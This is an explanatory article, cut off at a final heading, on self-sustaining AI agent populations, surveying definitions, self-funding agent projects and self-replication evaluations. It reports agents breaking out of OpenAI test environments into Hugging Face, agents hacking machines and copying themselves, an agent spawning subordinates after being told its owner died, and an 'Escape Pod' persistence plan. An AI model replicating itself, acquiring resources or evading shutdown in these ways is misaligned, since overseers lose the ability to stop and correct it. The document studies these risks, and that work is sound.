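# Self-sustaining AI populations: why AI agents that copy themselves and pay their own way are a concern, and how they could be prevented

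## What is a self-sustaining AI population?

A self-sustaining AI population is a set of AI agents that copy themselves and obtain the computing power they run on without a human sponsor. Someone has to write and start the first agent, but after that no person pays for the agents, and there may be no one who can shut them all down. As of early December 2026, nobody knows of a complete example, though engineers have built and tested most of the separate parts. People who work on computer security and AI policy take the idea seriously because the usual way to stop misbehaving software is to find its owner or close the owner's account, and these populations may have no owner.

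### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or making payments, towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model. Five hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up a terabyte, about the capacity of a laptop's disk. Small models take up far less space but make more mistakes. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a model with one billion weights, a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap home computer with a list of three devices it could control. The model soon issued a command for a garage light that did not exist.

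A model on its own only turns text into more text. The agent framework, the ordinary software around the model, gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The framework sends the model a goal, such as "Set up a Bitcoin wallet", and a description of the actions it can take. The model writes what to do next. The framework reads that text and carries out the action, for example by running a command or opening a web page. It then adds the result to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model for the next step.

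Every turn of that loop needs inference, which means running the trained model to get output, and this uses processors and electricity each time. An extra copy of most other software costs almost nothing to run. If an AI agent copies itself but cannot pay for inference, the copies sit idle. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball describes running cost as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI; people would have to devise any others.

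Whether an AI population can sustain itself depends as much on who holds the model weights as on who pays. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell inference to customers, whose accounts they can close. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its publisher cannot recall the copies. Banks require proof of identity to open an account, but a cryptocurrency wallet does not. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the funds, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can.

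### Four properties

The fullest definition so far comes from four computer scientists in Singapore and California. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use that title for a single agent that can fund, move, copy and adapt itself without human participation. They require four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a person overseeing it in real time.
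- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing power to keep itself going, with no fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, which makes it hard in practice for any one actor to shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as its surroundings change.

The persistence condition is only about whether one actor working alone could shut the agents down. Several hosting companies acting together might still be able to. An agent that moves from server to server and never exists in more than one copy could also meet the condition, and would be self-sovereign without being a population. A set of agents that fund and copy themselves but never change their methods would already be a self-sustaining population, though perhaps a short-lived one.

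The definition does not require an agent to have wishes of its own. Qu and colleagues confine their analysis to agents that pursue a top-level goal set by the developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and do not rewrite it. In Hyperdimensional, Ball paraphrases operational independence as the ability of an agent to decide what it wants to do, which is a much stronger condition than the original. But he also explains why the developer need not ask for survival. Even without consciousness, a capable agent with almost any long-running objective may find it rational to protect its money, passwords and copies, because losing them would frustrate the objective.

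### Four levels, and how to stop an agent at each

Qu and colleagues order the properties into four levels. Imaginary programmer Ines sets up an agent to subtitle short videos for paying customers.

At Level 1 the agent does the subtitling by itself, but everything it uses belongs to Ines: the server, the account with the model company, and the bank card. She can stop it by closing the program or changing a password, and the companies that supply her can stop it too.

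The agent reaches Level 2 when it has its own wallet and its income covers its costs, including the cost of failed attempts. Ines can now cancel her card and the agent will keep running. But it still runs on one server under one account. If someone gets the hosting company to shut that server down, the agent stops, however much money it has.

Level 3 removes that weak point. The agent rents further servers through the hosting companies' automated interfaces, sends over its keys, instructions and memory, and starts a copy on each. The copies form what the authors call a lineage, and the lineage survives as long as new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones:

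$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If the subtitlers start four copies a day and hosting companies find and remove three, the lineage grows by one a day. Stopping the lineage requires finding and removing copies across all hosts faster than new ones appear, or cutting off something that all the copies share.

The copies might share a wallet. If they all draw on a single fund that Ines set up, she can stop them by withdrawing the money. If each copy keeps its own wallet, she has neither control nor profit. In an intermediate arrangement, each copy keeps what it needs and passes part of any surplus to Ines, who then earns money from agents that no longer depend on her. The paper compares this to taxation, and predicts that developers will start with the arrangements that pay them.

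At Level 4 the copies also revise their own methods. They track their earnings and bans, propose a change, test it, adopt it, and undo it if results get worse. When the video sites begin blocking automated subtitlers, some copies disguise themselves better and others take up translation. No single person or company can stop them, and hosts, model companies and payment services acting together would have to keep up as the agents change tactics in response. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach", meaning that the agents run regardless of what Ines intended or now intends.

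The rungs are in this order partly for convenience. The order assumes that agents earn money before they spread, but a program that hijacks machines could spread without earning any.

### Unsupervised, rogue, unsponsored

An agent can work without supervision, go rogue, or run with nobody paying for it, and none of these implies the others. Much public discussion in 2026 confused the three.

An AI agent left to fix software bugs overnight is unsupervised, but the company using it pays for it, can read the record in the morning and is responsible for any damage. Millions of people now use AI in something like this way. This has little to do with self-sustaining populations, except that such populations also depend on agents that can work unsupervised.

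A rogue agent acts against the wishes of those responsible for it. The best-known case became public in July 2026. As The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* recounts, OpenAI had given several agents cybersecurity tasks in separate closed test environments, and some of the tasks were effectively impossible. The agents found ways to communicate, divided the work among themselves, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. No human had approved any of this. But the models' weights never left OpenAI's machines, and the agents did not try to copy them or to find computing power elsewhere. OpenAI paid for the whole episode, and as Hyperdimensional points out, someone could have unplugged the right computers as a last resort.

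Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. The objection is fair when the word suggests rebellion. In the narrow sense, "rogue" describes an agent's conduct and the wishes of the people responsible for it, which requires no theory of what goes on inside the model.

An agent that nobody pays to run may still be obedient. Ines's subtitlers at Level 3 do what she built them to do, and their customers are glad of it. Ball reports meeting people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe computation cannot be unsafe. Those agents would at first do what their makers wanted, but nobody would keep paying for them, and quite possibly nobody could be held accountable for them.

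### Copying the weights or copying the files

An agent can copy the model it runs on, or it can copy only the framework's files and rent the model.

An agent's files are easy to copy. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, the text files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the software. A home connection that uploads ten megabits a second can send those files in a fraction of a second, whereas a terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days. The new copy doesn't need the weights because it buys inference from a model company, as the old one did. Every step a copy takes therefore depends on a provider that could refuse to serve it. If one refuses, the agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model that many hosts offer.

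An agent that copies its model's weights does not need a model company. It does need a machine with enough memory and processing power, and if the model is not open-weight, someone must first steal the weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study, considers a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) that breaks into devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes and runs its model there. The worm either carries the model along or downloads it again from a public site. Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 such television boxes, at about one word every three or four seconds. A population of this kind would not earn or buy anything. It would have no sponsor, and the owners of the devices would unknowingly pay for it through their electricity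 bills.

The two routes also call for different defences, because model companies are well placed to notice agents that rent their models but can do nothing about agents that run their own copy of a model.

### How the idea developed

People have worried about programs that spread by themselves since the first computer viruses. In 2023, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent organisation METR, gave this worry a definite form for language models by coining the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment and colleagues counted a system as capable of it to the extent that it could make money, use the money to get more computing power, install its own weights and framework on new machines, improve itself, and recognise when a strategy was failing and try another. They did not require that the agent be able to steal its own weights,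 because they wanted the threshold to bound the risk even if the weights had already been stolen or leaked.

Their four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks, and the team judged them far from the threshold. The team worried that it would be hard to say what a system could do once it had crossed the threshold, because that would mean considering years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

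Later work broke the ability into parts that others could test. RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, has 86 tasks in four domains: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, copying onto new machines, and staying there for long periods. Staying on machines, which was not a separate item on the 2023 list, has turned out to be among the harder domains.

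By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards money and responsibility. *Sovereign Agents* (February 2026) argues that some agents persist because of the technical infrastructure they run on, and that responsibility spreads so thinly across its layers that ordinary oversight fails. The definition of the self-sovereign agent followed in April. Its four properties match the four abilities of 2023 fairly closely, but a self-sovereign agent must actually keep itself going, whereas the older term describes what a system could do if it tried. A model can therefore pass every replication test even if no self-sustaining population exists. Both terms remain in use, and Zhou and Freeman still wrote of autonomous replication and adaptation in October.

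### No complete example yet

Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed. They attributed this to limited evidence that agents could support themselves financially over long periods, to small errors that accumulate over long tasks, and to self-modification, which tends to break things that used to work. Agents have improved a good deal since, but none is yet fully self-sovereign. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", the Anthropic researchers wrote in October, as quoted by Saxton. The same month, Sourbut (2026) categorized the year's incidents in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* and found that agents had already broken out of containment and into other people's systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

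Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of recent TechCrunch reporting, also says that agents have made working copies of themselves in controlled tests, but that outside the laboratory they still lack lasting access to servers and the money to pay for it. Engineers have so far contained the incidents by switching the models off. All this evidence is limited to what people have noticed, so nobody can rule out a small population that already exists. A handful of agents quietly doing lawful work on rented servers would look much like any other small web business.

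The closest recent case is small and rests on one developer's account. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports from South Korea that in November 2026 the developer told several agents that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them checked when its subscription would run out, opened a wallet, started about forty subordinate agents and won about five dollars in online contests within 30 hours. It stopped working when the developer cut off its internet connection and cloud account.

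## Has anyone tried to build one?

At least five groups have tried to build software that pays its own way or copies itself, but none has shown an AI population supporting itself on its own earnings. Some of their agents held real money and some made working copies of themselves. In the projects that ran on the live internet, though, people still paid most of the bills or repaired the agents when they broke.

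People had this idea before language models made it plausible. In 2022, three researchers in Japan put a self-copying program on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where the coins have no value. They wanted agents that live for themselves and not as tools for people (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024, *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*).

### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

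Two years later, Truth Terminal became the first chatbot to acquire a large amount of money. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, set it up as performance art. It was a language model with its own account on the social network X, where its absurd and provocative posts drew a large audience. According to Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, it asked for money and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. They say the chatbot then issued GOAT, a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency that people buy as a joke or a bet. The usual account is that a stranger issued the coin and the chatbot promoted it. Hu and Rong say its valuation peaked at $1 billion in December 2024.

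Andreessen's money was a gift, and a valuation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, though the holders could never all have sold at that price. Still, $50,000 would pay for a modest chatbot for years, so Truth Terminal had enough money but lacked persistence. Hu and Rong describe no attempt by the chatbot to rent its own servers or copy itself.

Spore.fun was designed to let AI agents reproduce as well as pay their own way. Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network, which rents out computing power for cryptocurrency, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent issued its own memecoin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. It ran inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, so nobody could take its keys. If buyers pushed the coin's valuation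 to $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The program copied the agent's settings, randomly changed some of them, such as how often it posted, and gave the child its own wallet and coin. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself.

The original agent had thirteen descendants over four generations. The second generation had two members, Adam and Eve, and the next three had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen were dead, while the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

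People made more of the decisions than the project's slogan, "AI must be created only by AI", suggests. Automated traders called snipers ruined the early launches by watching the public wallets that funded each birth and buying up the first supply of the new coin as soon as it appeared. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven candidate coins. When ordinary buyers complained, the developers wrote another that abandoned any launch with suspicious early buying. Holders of a parent's coin voted on the character and purpose of its children, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). The developers also kept a kill switch.

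Of the four properties that Qu and colleagues require, Spore.fun came closest to resource autonomy, but only while speculators were buying. Hu and Rong judge that an agent's prospects depended more on public excitement than on anything in its design. Adaptation came mostly from the developers, who wrote the defences that mattered. Persistence was also weak. Sealed hardware protected each agent's keys, but all the agents rented from the same network and found buyers through X. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend any it considers inauthentic.

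### Automaton

Truth Terminal and Spore.fun depended on gifts and speculation. Automaton, which the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen released in February 2026, is based on the premise that an agent should support itself by working. Wen announced it on X as the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reported this claim along with a warning from Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, about AI autonomy without strong human alignment. On the project's website, Wen wrote of the first agent, "It is running. It is earning." Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quoted that line and was enthusiastic, but described the product as an economic wrapper around existing AI models.

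That fairly describes the published code and documentation of Conway Research's *Automaton*. The person who starts an agent, called its creator, supplies a name, a first instruction and the address of the creator's own wallet. The program then generates an Ethereum wallet for the agent, which also serves as its identity. The agent uses this wallet to sign in to Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service, which doesn't require a human account. There it can rent machines, register web domains and buy inference on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. It pays in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar.

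At each turn, the framework shows the model its balance and history, and a scheduled program keeps checking the balance while the agent sleeps. An agent with plenty of credit uses a top model. As its credit falls, the framework moves it to a cheaper model, wakes it less often and drops inessential tasks. If the credit falls further, the agent keeps inference to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue. At zero it stops, though its creator can put this off by sending money. The documentation gives creators commands to see the agent's status, read its logs and add funds.

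A successful agent can copy itself. It rents a new machine, puts money in a wallet for the copy, writes the copy's first instruction and leaves it to run. The two agents can exchange messages, and the framework records which agent created which.

Every child agent inherits three fixed laws. The first forbids harm, including fraud and breaking into other people's systems, even if the agent must shut down to obey it. The second requires the agent to live by honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The third forbids deception but lets the agent keep its strategy from strangers. An agent may rewrite its own source code but not these laws, and its creator has the right to audit every change. The audit log is in a folder on the machine the agent operates. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that a constitution does not make an agent aligned, and an agent can still break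 a rule it cannot edit.

Nobody has published figures for how many automatons ran, what they earned or how long they lasted. The closest source is an interview Wen gave on 19 February, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Wen spoke of thousands of agents, citing thousands of copies that were checking GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the latest version. This suggests the copies were running, but not that they were earning money. Wen also described loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, using it up within minutes, and running his personal credit cards up to their limits. Agents that depended on his money were not supporting themselves. He was vague about revenue, explaining that agents with a profitable method keep it to themselves, as human traders do. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether any agent made a profit.

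An agent that calls itself Fortune Cat and writes as Tiphis described running on Conway Cloud in *Surviving as an AI Agent*. After nearly ten days, it had $7.61 left. All 371 worker agents it had started had failed, which it attributed to network faults, timeouts and too little starting money. It listed several "revenue models that actually work" but didn't say how much any of them earned, and it ended by asking readers for tips.

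Build or Die, a separate platform with the same earn-or-die rule, publishes a list of agents that have shut down, called *The Graveyard*, which had 66 entries by May 2026. Of the twenty on its first page, six ran out of budget and users shut down five; the other nine have no cause label. One agent woke 950 times without receiving a call, and another received five calls, all free. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it gives no survival rate, and its epitaphs are too jokey to count as careful records. Still, the entries fit Fortune Cat's account better than Wen's website.

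There is evidence that an automaton can operate independently for days at a time, but very little evidence that it has the other three properties it is designed to have. Nobody has documented the earnings that resource autonomy would need. Copying adds little persistence when parent and child both run on Conway Cloud, because its operator could shut them down together. An agent can edit its own code, but no published result shows that an edit made one more profitable.

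### OpenLife

A research project in Japan, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), kept much better records. In spring 2026 it gave each of six agents $600 to cover its running costs until the money ran out. Two agents used Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used an open-weight model. None earned enough to continue, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running.

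The agent called sami gathered its essays into a short book around its 79th day, and about a week later a stranger bought a copy for $5, equal to eight hours of its allowance. The researchers count this sale as the first income an agent earned outside any task they had set. On its blog, samiopenlife, sami also reports in *What $15 a Day Buys You* that it made $50 from a bot it had built earlier, or a little over three days' allowance.

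A more dramatic version of this story circulated online. In Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, the researchers walk away, five agents run out of money and shut down, and sami survives by freelancing. But Masumori and colleagues, whose account runs to mid-June, had not walked away. They opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures, made changes that the agents requested, and could halt any agent. Sami did not depend on freelancing to survive, since it was living on the same allowance as the others.

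The researchers also rewrote the agents' instructions. OpenClaw, the framework the agents ran on, came with a rule against pursuing self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the researchers removed the rule and described the agent to the model as "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity then rose steeply, but the researchers had changed several things at once and acknowledge that they cannot tell what emerged on its own from what they had suggested. Income did not rise with activity. The researchers found that a model that competently solves problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it running.

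OpenLife therefore lacked resource autonomy. Its agents outlined a way to persist, an "Escape Pod" procedure that would move an encrypted copy of an agent to another machine once its peers agreed that its old machine had died. Masumori and colleagues do not report that the agents ever used it. The agents were better at adapting. After one of them ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email, they began keeping a trust rating for each contact.

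### Breeding without an AI model

Copying and budgeting may be the easy part, since they do not even need a language model. Two researchers in Delft wrote a program that rents a server with Bitcoin, shares freely licensed videos from it and rents further servers for its offspring. As Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) describe in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, each node checks its finances every twelve hours. It may renew its lease, have a child or, if it is nearly broke, send its last coins to the richest living node it knows. Each node inherits a number $c$ for caution, between 0.35 and 0.9, and may have a child only if it would afterwards still have enough money for

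$$T = 60(1 + c)\ \text{days}$$

of running costs. A node with $c = 0.5$ must keep 90 days in hand. The child receives 40% of the Bitcoin that remains after the parent has paid for its server, and a slightly altered $c$.

The researchers ran this program against replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and the server market. Starting with €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 nodes before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it held between 40 and 80 nodes over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Less cautious lines reproduced faster when income was high. The researchers had expected cautious lines to survive better when income paused, but they did not, so selection favoured the less cautious ones.

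The fleet's income is simulated, so the experiment skips the problem of earning money, which OpenLife failed to solve. The fleet is also still under human control, because every node checks a code repository once a minute and installs any new code. The researchers expect to replace this arrangement with a voting system.

Another academic project, described in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), has built an agent that pays an automatic living cost in each cycle and cannot proceed if its account falls too low. Its designers write that an agent that also earns enough to cover its costs is "not yet realised".

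### What the builders want

Money explains some of this, since Conway Cloud and Phala Network both sell the computing power their agents must buy to keep running. A larger population means more customers, whether or not the agents prosper. In February, though, Wen was spending heavily and had announced no funding or company behind Conway.

Other builders want to run experiments. Researchers in artificial life have long known that simulated creatures stop producing anything new once they have exhausted a closed world. Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun because the open internet might not be exhausted in the same way. Masumori and colleagues wanted to find out whether an agent can maintain itself on real platforms, among strangers.

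Some builders also have ideological motives. Wen believes that AI lacks permission, not ability, because, as ChainCatcher quotes him, the existing internet assumes that its users are human. He expects agents to outnumber people eventually, and he argues that building them in public is safer than letting others do so in secret. Open code lets anyone see what an agent can do, but not how many are running or where their money comes from, and Wen himself would not give details about the money. Dogariu and Pouwelse object instead that a single operator can take material offline under commercial, legal or political pressure. They propose a fleet with no operator, which would also leave a court with nobody to give orders to.

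Most of these builders kept some way of stopping their agents. Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that he has met well-resourced people who intend to give up control of theirs altogether. He doesn't name them, so others can't check how serious their plans are. He thinks people may one day regard such a release as a crime, or at least a grave sin, but he doesn't expect anyone to prevent it. Qu and colleagues also think someone might release such agents as an open-ended experiment, in the spirit of Bitcoin's early days.

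Judging by attempts so far, a swarm released with a small sum would soon run out of money. A rich sponsor could avoid this by leaving an endowment, and nobody would need to stay involved after the first payment. At OpenLife's rate of $15 a day per agent, a million dollars would keep a hundred agents running for almost two years, even if they earned nothing.

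## Can AI systems copy themselves without help?

An endowment would keep a fixed number of agents running until the money ran out. To grow in number or survive the loss of a server, agents must be able to set up working copies of themselves. They can now do this in the laboratory if a person tells them to and researchers have prepared the machines. Since December 2024, several teams have watched agents install and run language models on other computers without further human help. Since May 2026, agents have done so on computers they first had to break into. No agent is known to have copied itself outside a test.

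In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a system succeeds when it tries to copy itself (capability) and whether it tries at all (propensity). Nearly all the published numbers measure capability. Researchers tell an agent to copy itself and count how often it succeeds. The few tests of propensity come last in this section because their results need to be interpreted differently.

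### The first tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first test of the whole process, described in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave each agent command-line access to a computer and a short instruction to replicate itself. The agent had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them, and start the copy as a second running system. An agent built on Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten runs and one built on Alibaba's Qwen in nine, according to *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, a Czech news report from Živě.cz. The report also describes an agent that decided its computer was faulty and restarted it as a repair, which shut down the agent.

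A post on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, was sceptical of the result. It described the task as rather trivial, about thirty steps of writing code and operating a command line, which language models do well. The critic also thought there were too few trials, but accepted that the agents had copied both weights and framework and had adjusted their plans after errors.

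The Fudan team responded to the complaint about numbers with a larger study. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 of them copied themselves. They counted a run as a success only if the agent created a separate, running copy that had the same functions as the original and would keep working if the original shut down. They therefore mainly used open-weight models, which a copy can run without relying on a model company.

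Larger models were better at copying themselves, with success rates rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, succeeded. Nobody had trained these models to copy themselves, so the skill seems to come with general competence at computer work. However, the agents already had access to the target machine, and both it and the original were virtual machines on one physical server.

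RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of 86 tasks, gave a more cautious picture a month later. Black and colleagues grouped the tasks into 20 families and scored each model by the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of 20 when they used only the hardest variants. This is a generous measure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

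$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which passes one half when $p$ is only about 7%. An agent that fails at thirteen attempts in fourteen would still meet the standard.

Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and get model weights out past simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues added that even a model that succeeded on every task might not be able to carry out the whole replication in one go.

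The two teams disagreed less than their headlines suggest. The Fudan researchers gave the agent a machine and access to the weights, so it only had to make the copy. The UK institute also tested whether models could obtain a machine and keep it, and those were the steps where the models failed.

### Breaking in as well as copying

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested agents that had to break into the target machine, whereas the Fudan agents started with access. Air and colleagues gave each agent a single prompt to take over one named machine and set up a full copy of a model and its framework there. They varied the wording of the prompt, ran more than 1,000 experiments, and counted a success when the new copy answered requests. The targets ran websites that the researchers had built, each with a security weakness.

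| Model | Whose weights it copied | Runs, without refusals | Took over the target | Moved the weights | Working copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | its own | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
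| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | its own | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's models went from no successes in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 with GPT-5.4. Anthropic's models improved most sharply, from a 6% success rate to 81% in nine months, a rise too large to be chance even with a few dozen runs per model. Nearly all of that improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already took over every target, but it usually failed to move the 119 gigabytes of weights. Opus 4.5 moved them but could not get the copy running.

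These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it attempted but 15% of all runs. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40.

In the Claude and GPT tests, the agents copied another model, Qwen, rather than themselves. An agent that calls Claude or GPT over the internet cannot read that model's weights, so Air and colleagues put Qwen's weights on the agent's starting machine and had the agent install those. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into a simple target and set up someone else's model. The researchers intended it as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* calls this arrangement simulated replication.

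If Opus 4.6 starts a chain, the first copy appears 81% of the time, but that copy is a Qwen, and Qwen copied itself onto the same target in 19% of runs. The chance of two successive copies is therefore about $0.81 \times 0.19$, or 15%, and every later step depends on Qwen alone. For Claude itself to spread, an agent would have to steal Claude's weights, or copy only its framework's files and keep buying inference from Anthropic, and Palisade tested neither.

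The open-weight results have no such complication, since those models did copy themselves, and some of their copies went on to make further copies. The larger Qwen completed a second step in 9% of the runs it did not refuse and a third in 6%, exploiting a different weakness each time. In a separate demonstration, the researchers set up four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to the 27-billion-weight Qwen on the first. It reached the other three in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine, and the researchers then stopped it. One completed chain is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that copying can work between separate computers as well as between compartments of one.

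### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Palisade told its agents which machine to attack. A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto tested an agent that had to choose its own targets. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and household-type devices, and planted common weaknesses in each. They released the worm 15 times and let it run unaided for seven days each time. On average it found 31.3 weaknesses, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

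The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. It installed the model on captured machines that had such a chip. On weaker ones it installed only the framework, which sent its queries to a captured machine that had the model. So some of the 20.4 copies were complete, while others relied on another captured machine for the model, much as an agent that rents its model relies on the provider.

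In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, breaks the worm's performance into three stages. It found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited those it found about 53% of the time, and then copied itself in 88% of cases:

$$0.80 \times 0.53 \times 0.88 \approx 0.37$$

A full attack thus worked a little more than one time in three. The worm still reached more than a third of the network, presumably because it had a week to try again. Clark also notes that the researchers supplied ready-made tools for the copying stage, so the 88% rate is weaker evidence of the model's own ability than the other two rates.

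Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models because they left out this kind of help. They say such models can reason well enough but know too little, and that a framework that supplies the right facts at the right moment makes up for much of the gap. As evidence, they report that the worm exploited three weaknesses made public only after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. The team has, for good reason, withheld the model's name and the framework's design, so outside researchers cannot yet check how much each contributed to the worm's performance.

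### Small models on household devices

The Anthropic worm study of October 2026 tested whether AI systems could copy themselves without powerful chips. In one part, which tested whether cheap hardware can run a useful model at all, a model ran very slowly across 15 television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had four gigabytes of memory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In another part, a model with nine billion weights had to get itself or a similar model running on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman found that it succeeded on eight of nine types.

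To test whether an agent could spread, the researchers set up eight cloud machines to imitate Android devices. They put an agent on one and instructed it to find the others, copy itself over and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models completed the whole task, though several could do individual steps.

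Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 installed a model about ninety times smaller than itself, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, on the imitation devices. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for those devices, so it ran on a separate server. Pan and colleagues included the same small Llama among the 32 systems they tested in 2025, and the smallest model to succeed in their study had 14 billion weights. The installed Llamas very probably could not have copied themselves.

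Anthropic's researchers acknowledge most of this. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), they call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices require no login. They also warn that small models may be months away from replicating on such devices. This assumes that small models will improve at their historical rate, in which case one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, a date the researchers describe as a rough estimate.

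Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected more bluntly that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the devices were open. According to Nolan, Kurtzer thought the researchers had set the experiment up to succeed and it still did not show what they announced. Kurtzer is right that no small model replicated itself. The experiment does support the narrower finding that a small model can get inference working on unfamiliar hardware, which ordinary worms cannot do.

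When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, though the model itself did not change. This less noticed result may matter more for populations that last, because a lineage of agents could become more competent just by passing on what worked.

A Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself in Palisade's test in the spring, but no model of that size finished Anthropic's test in the autumn. Palisade's agent had one named target with a powerful chip, handed the copying to a new helper agent, and needed to succeed only once, while Anthropic's had to search a network and deal with several low-capacity devices in a row. Small models lose track of long tasks, so their results depend heavily on how the researchers divide up the work.

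### What the objections leave standing

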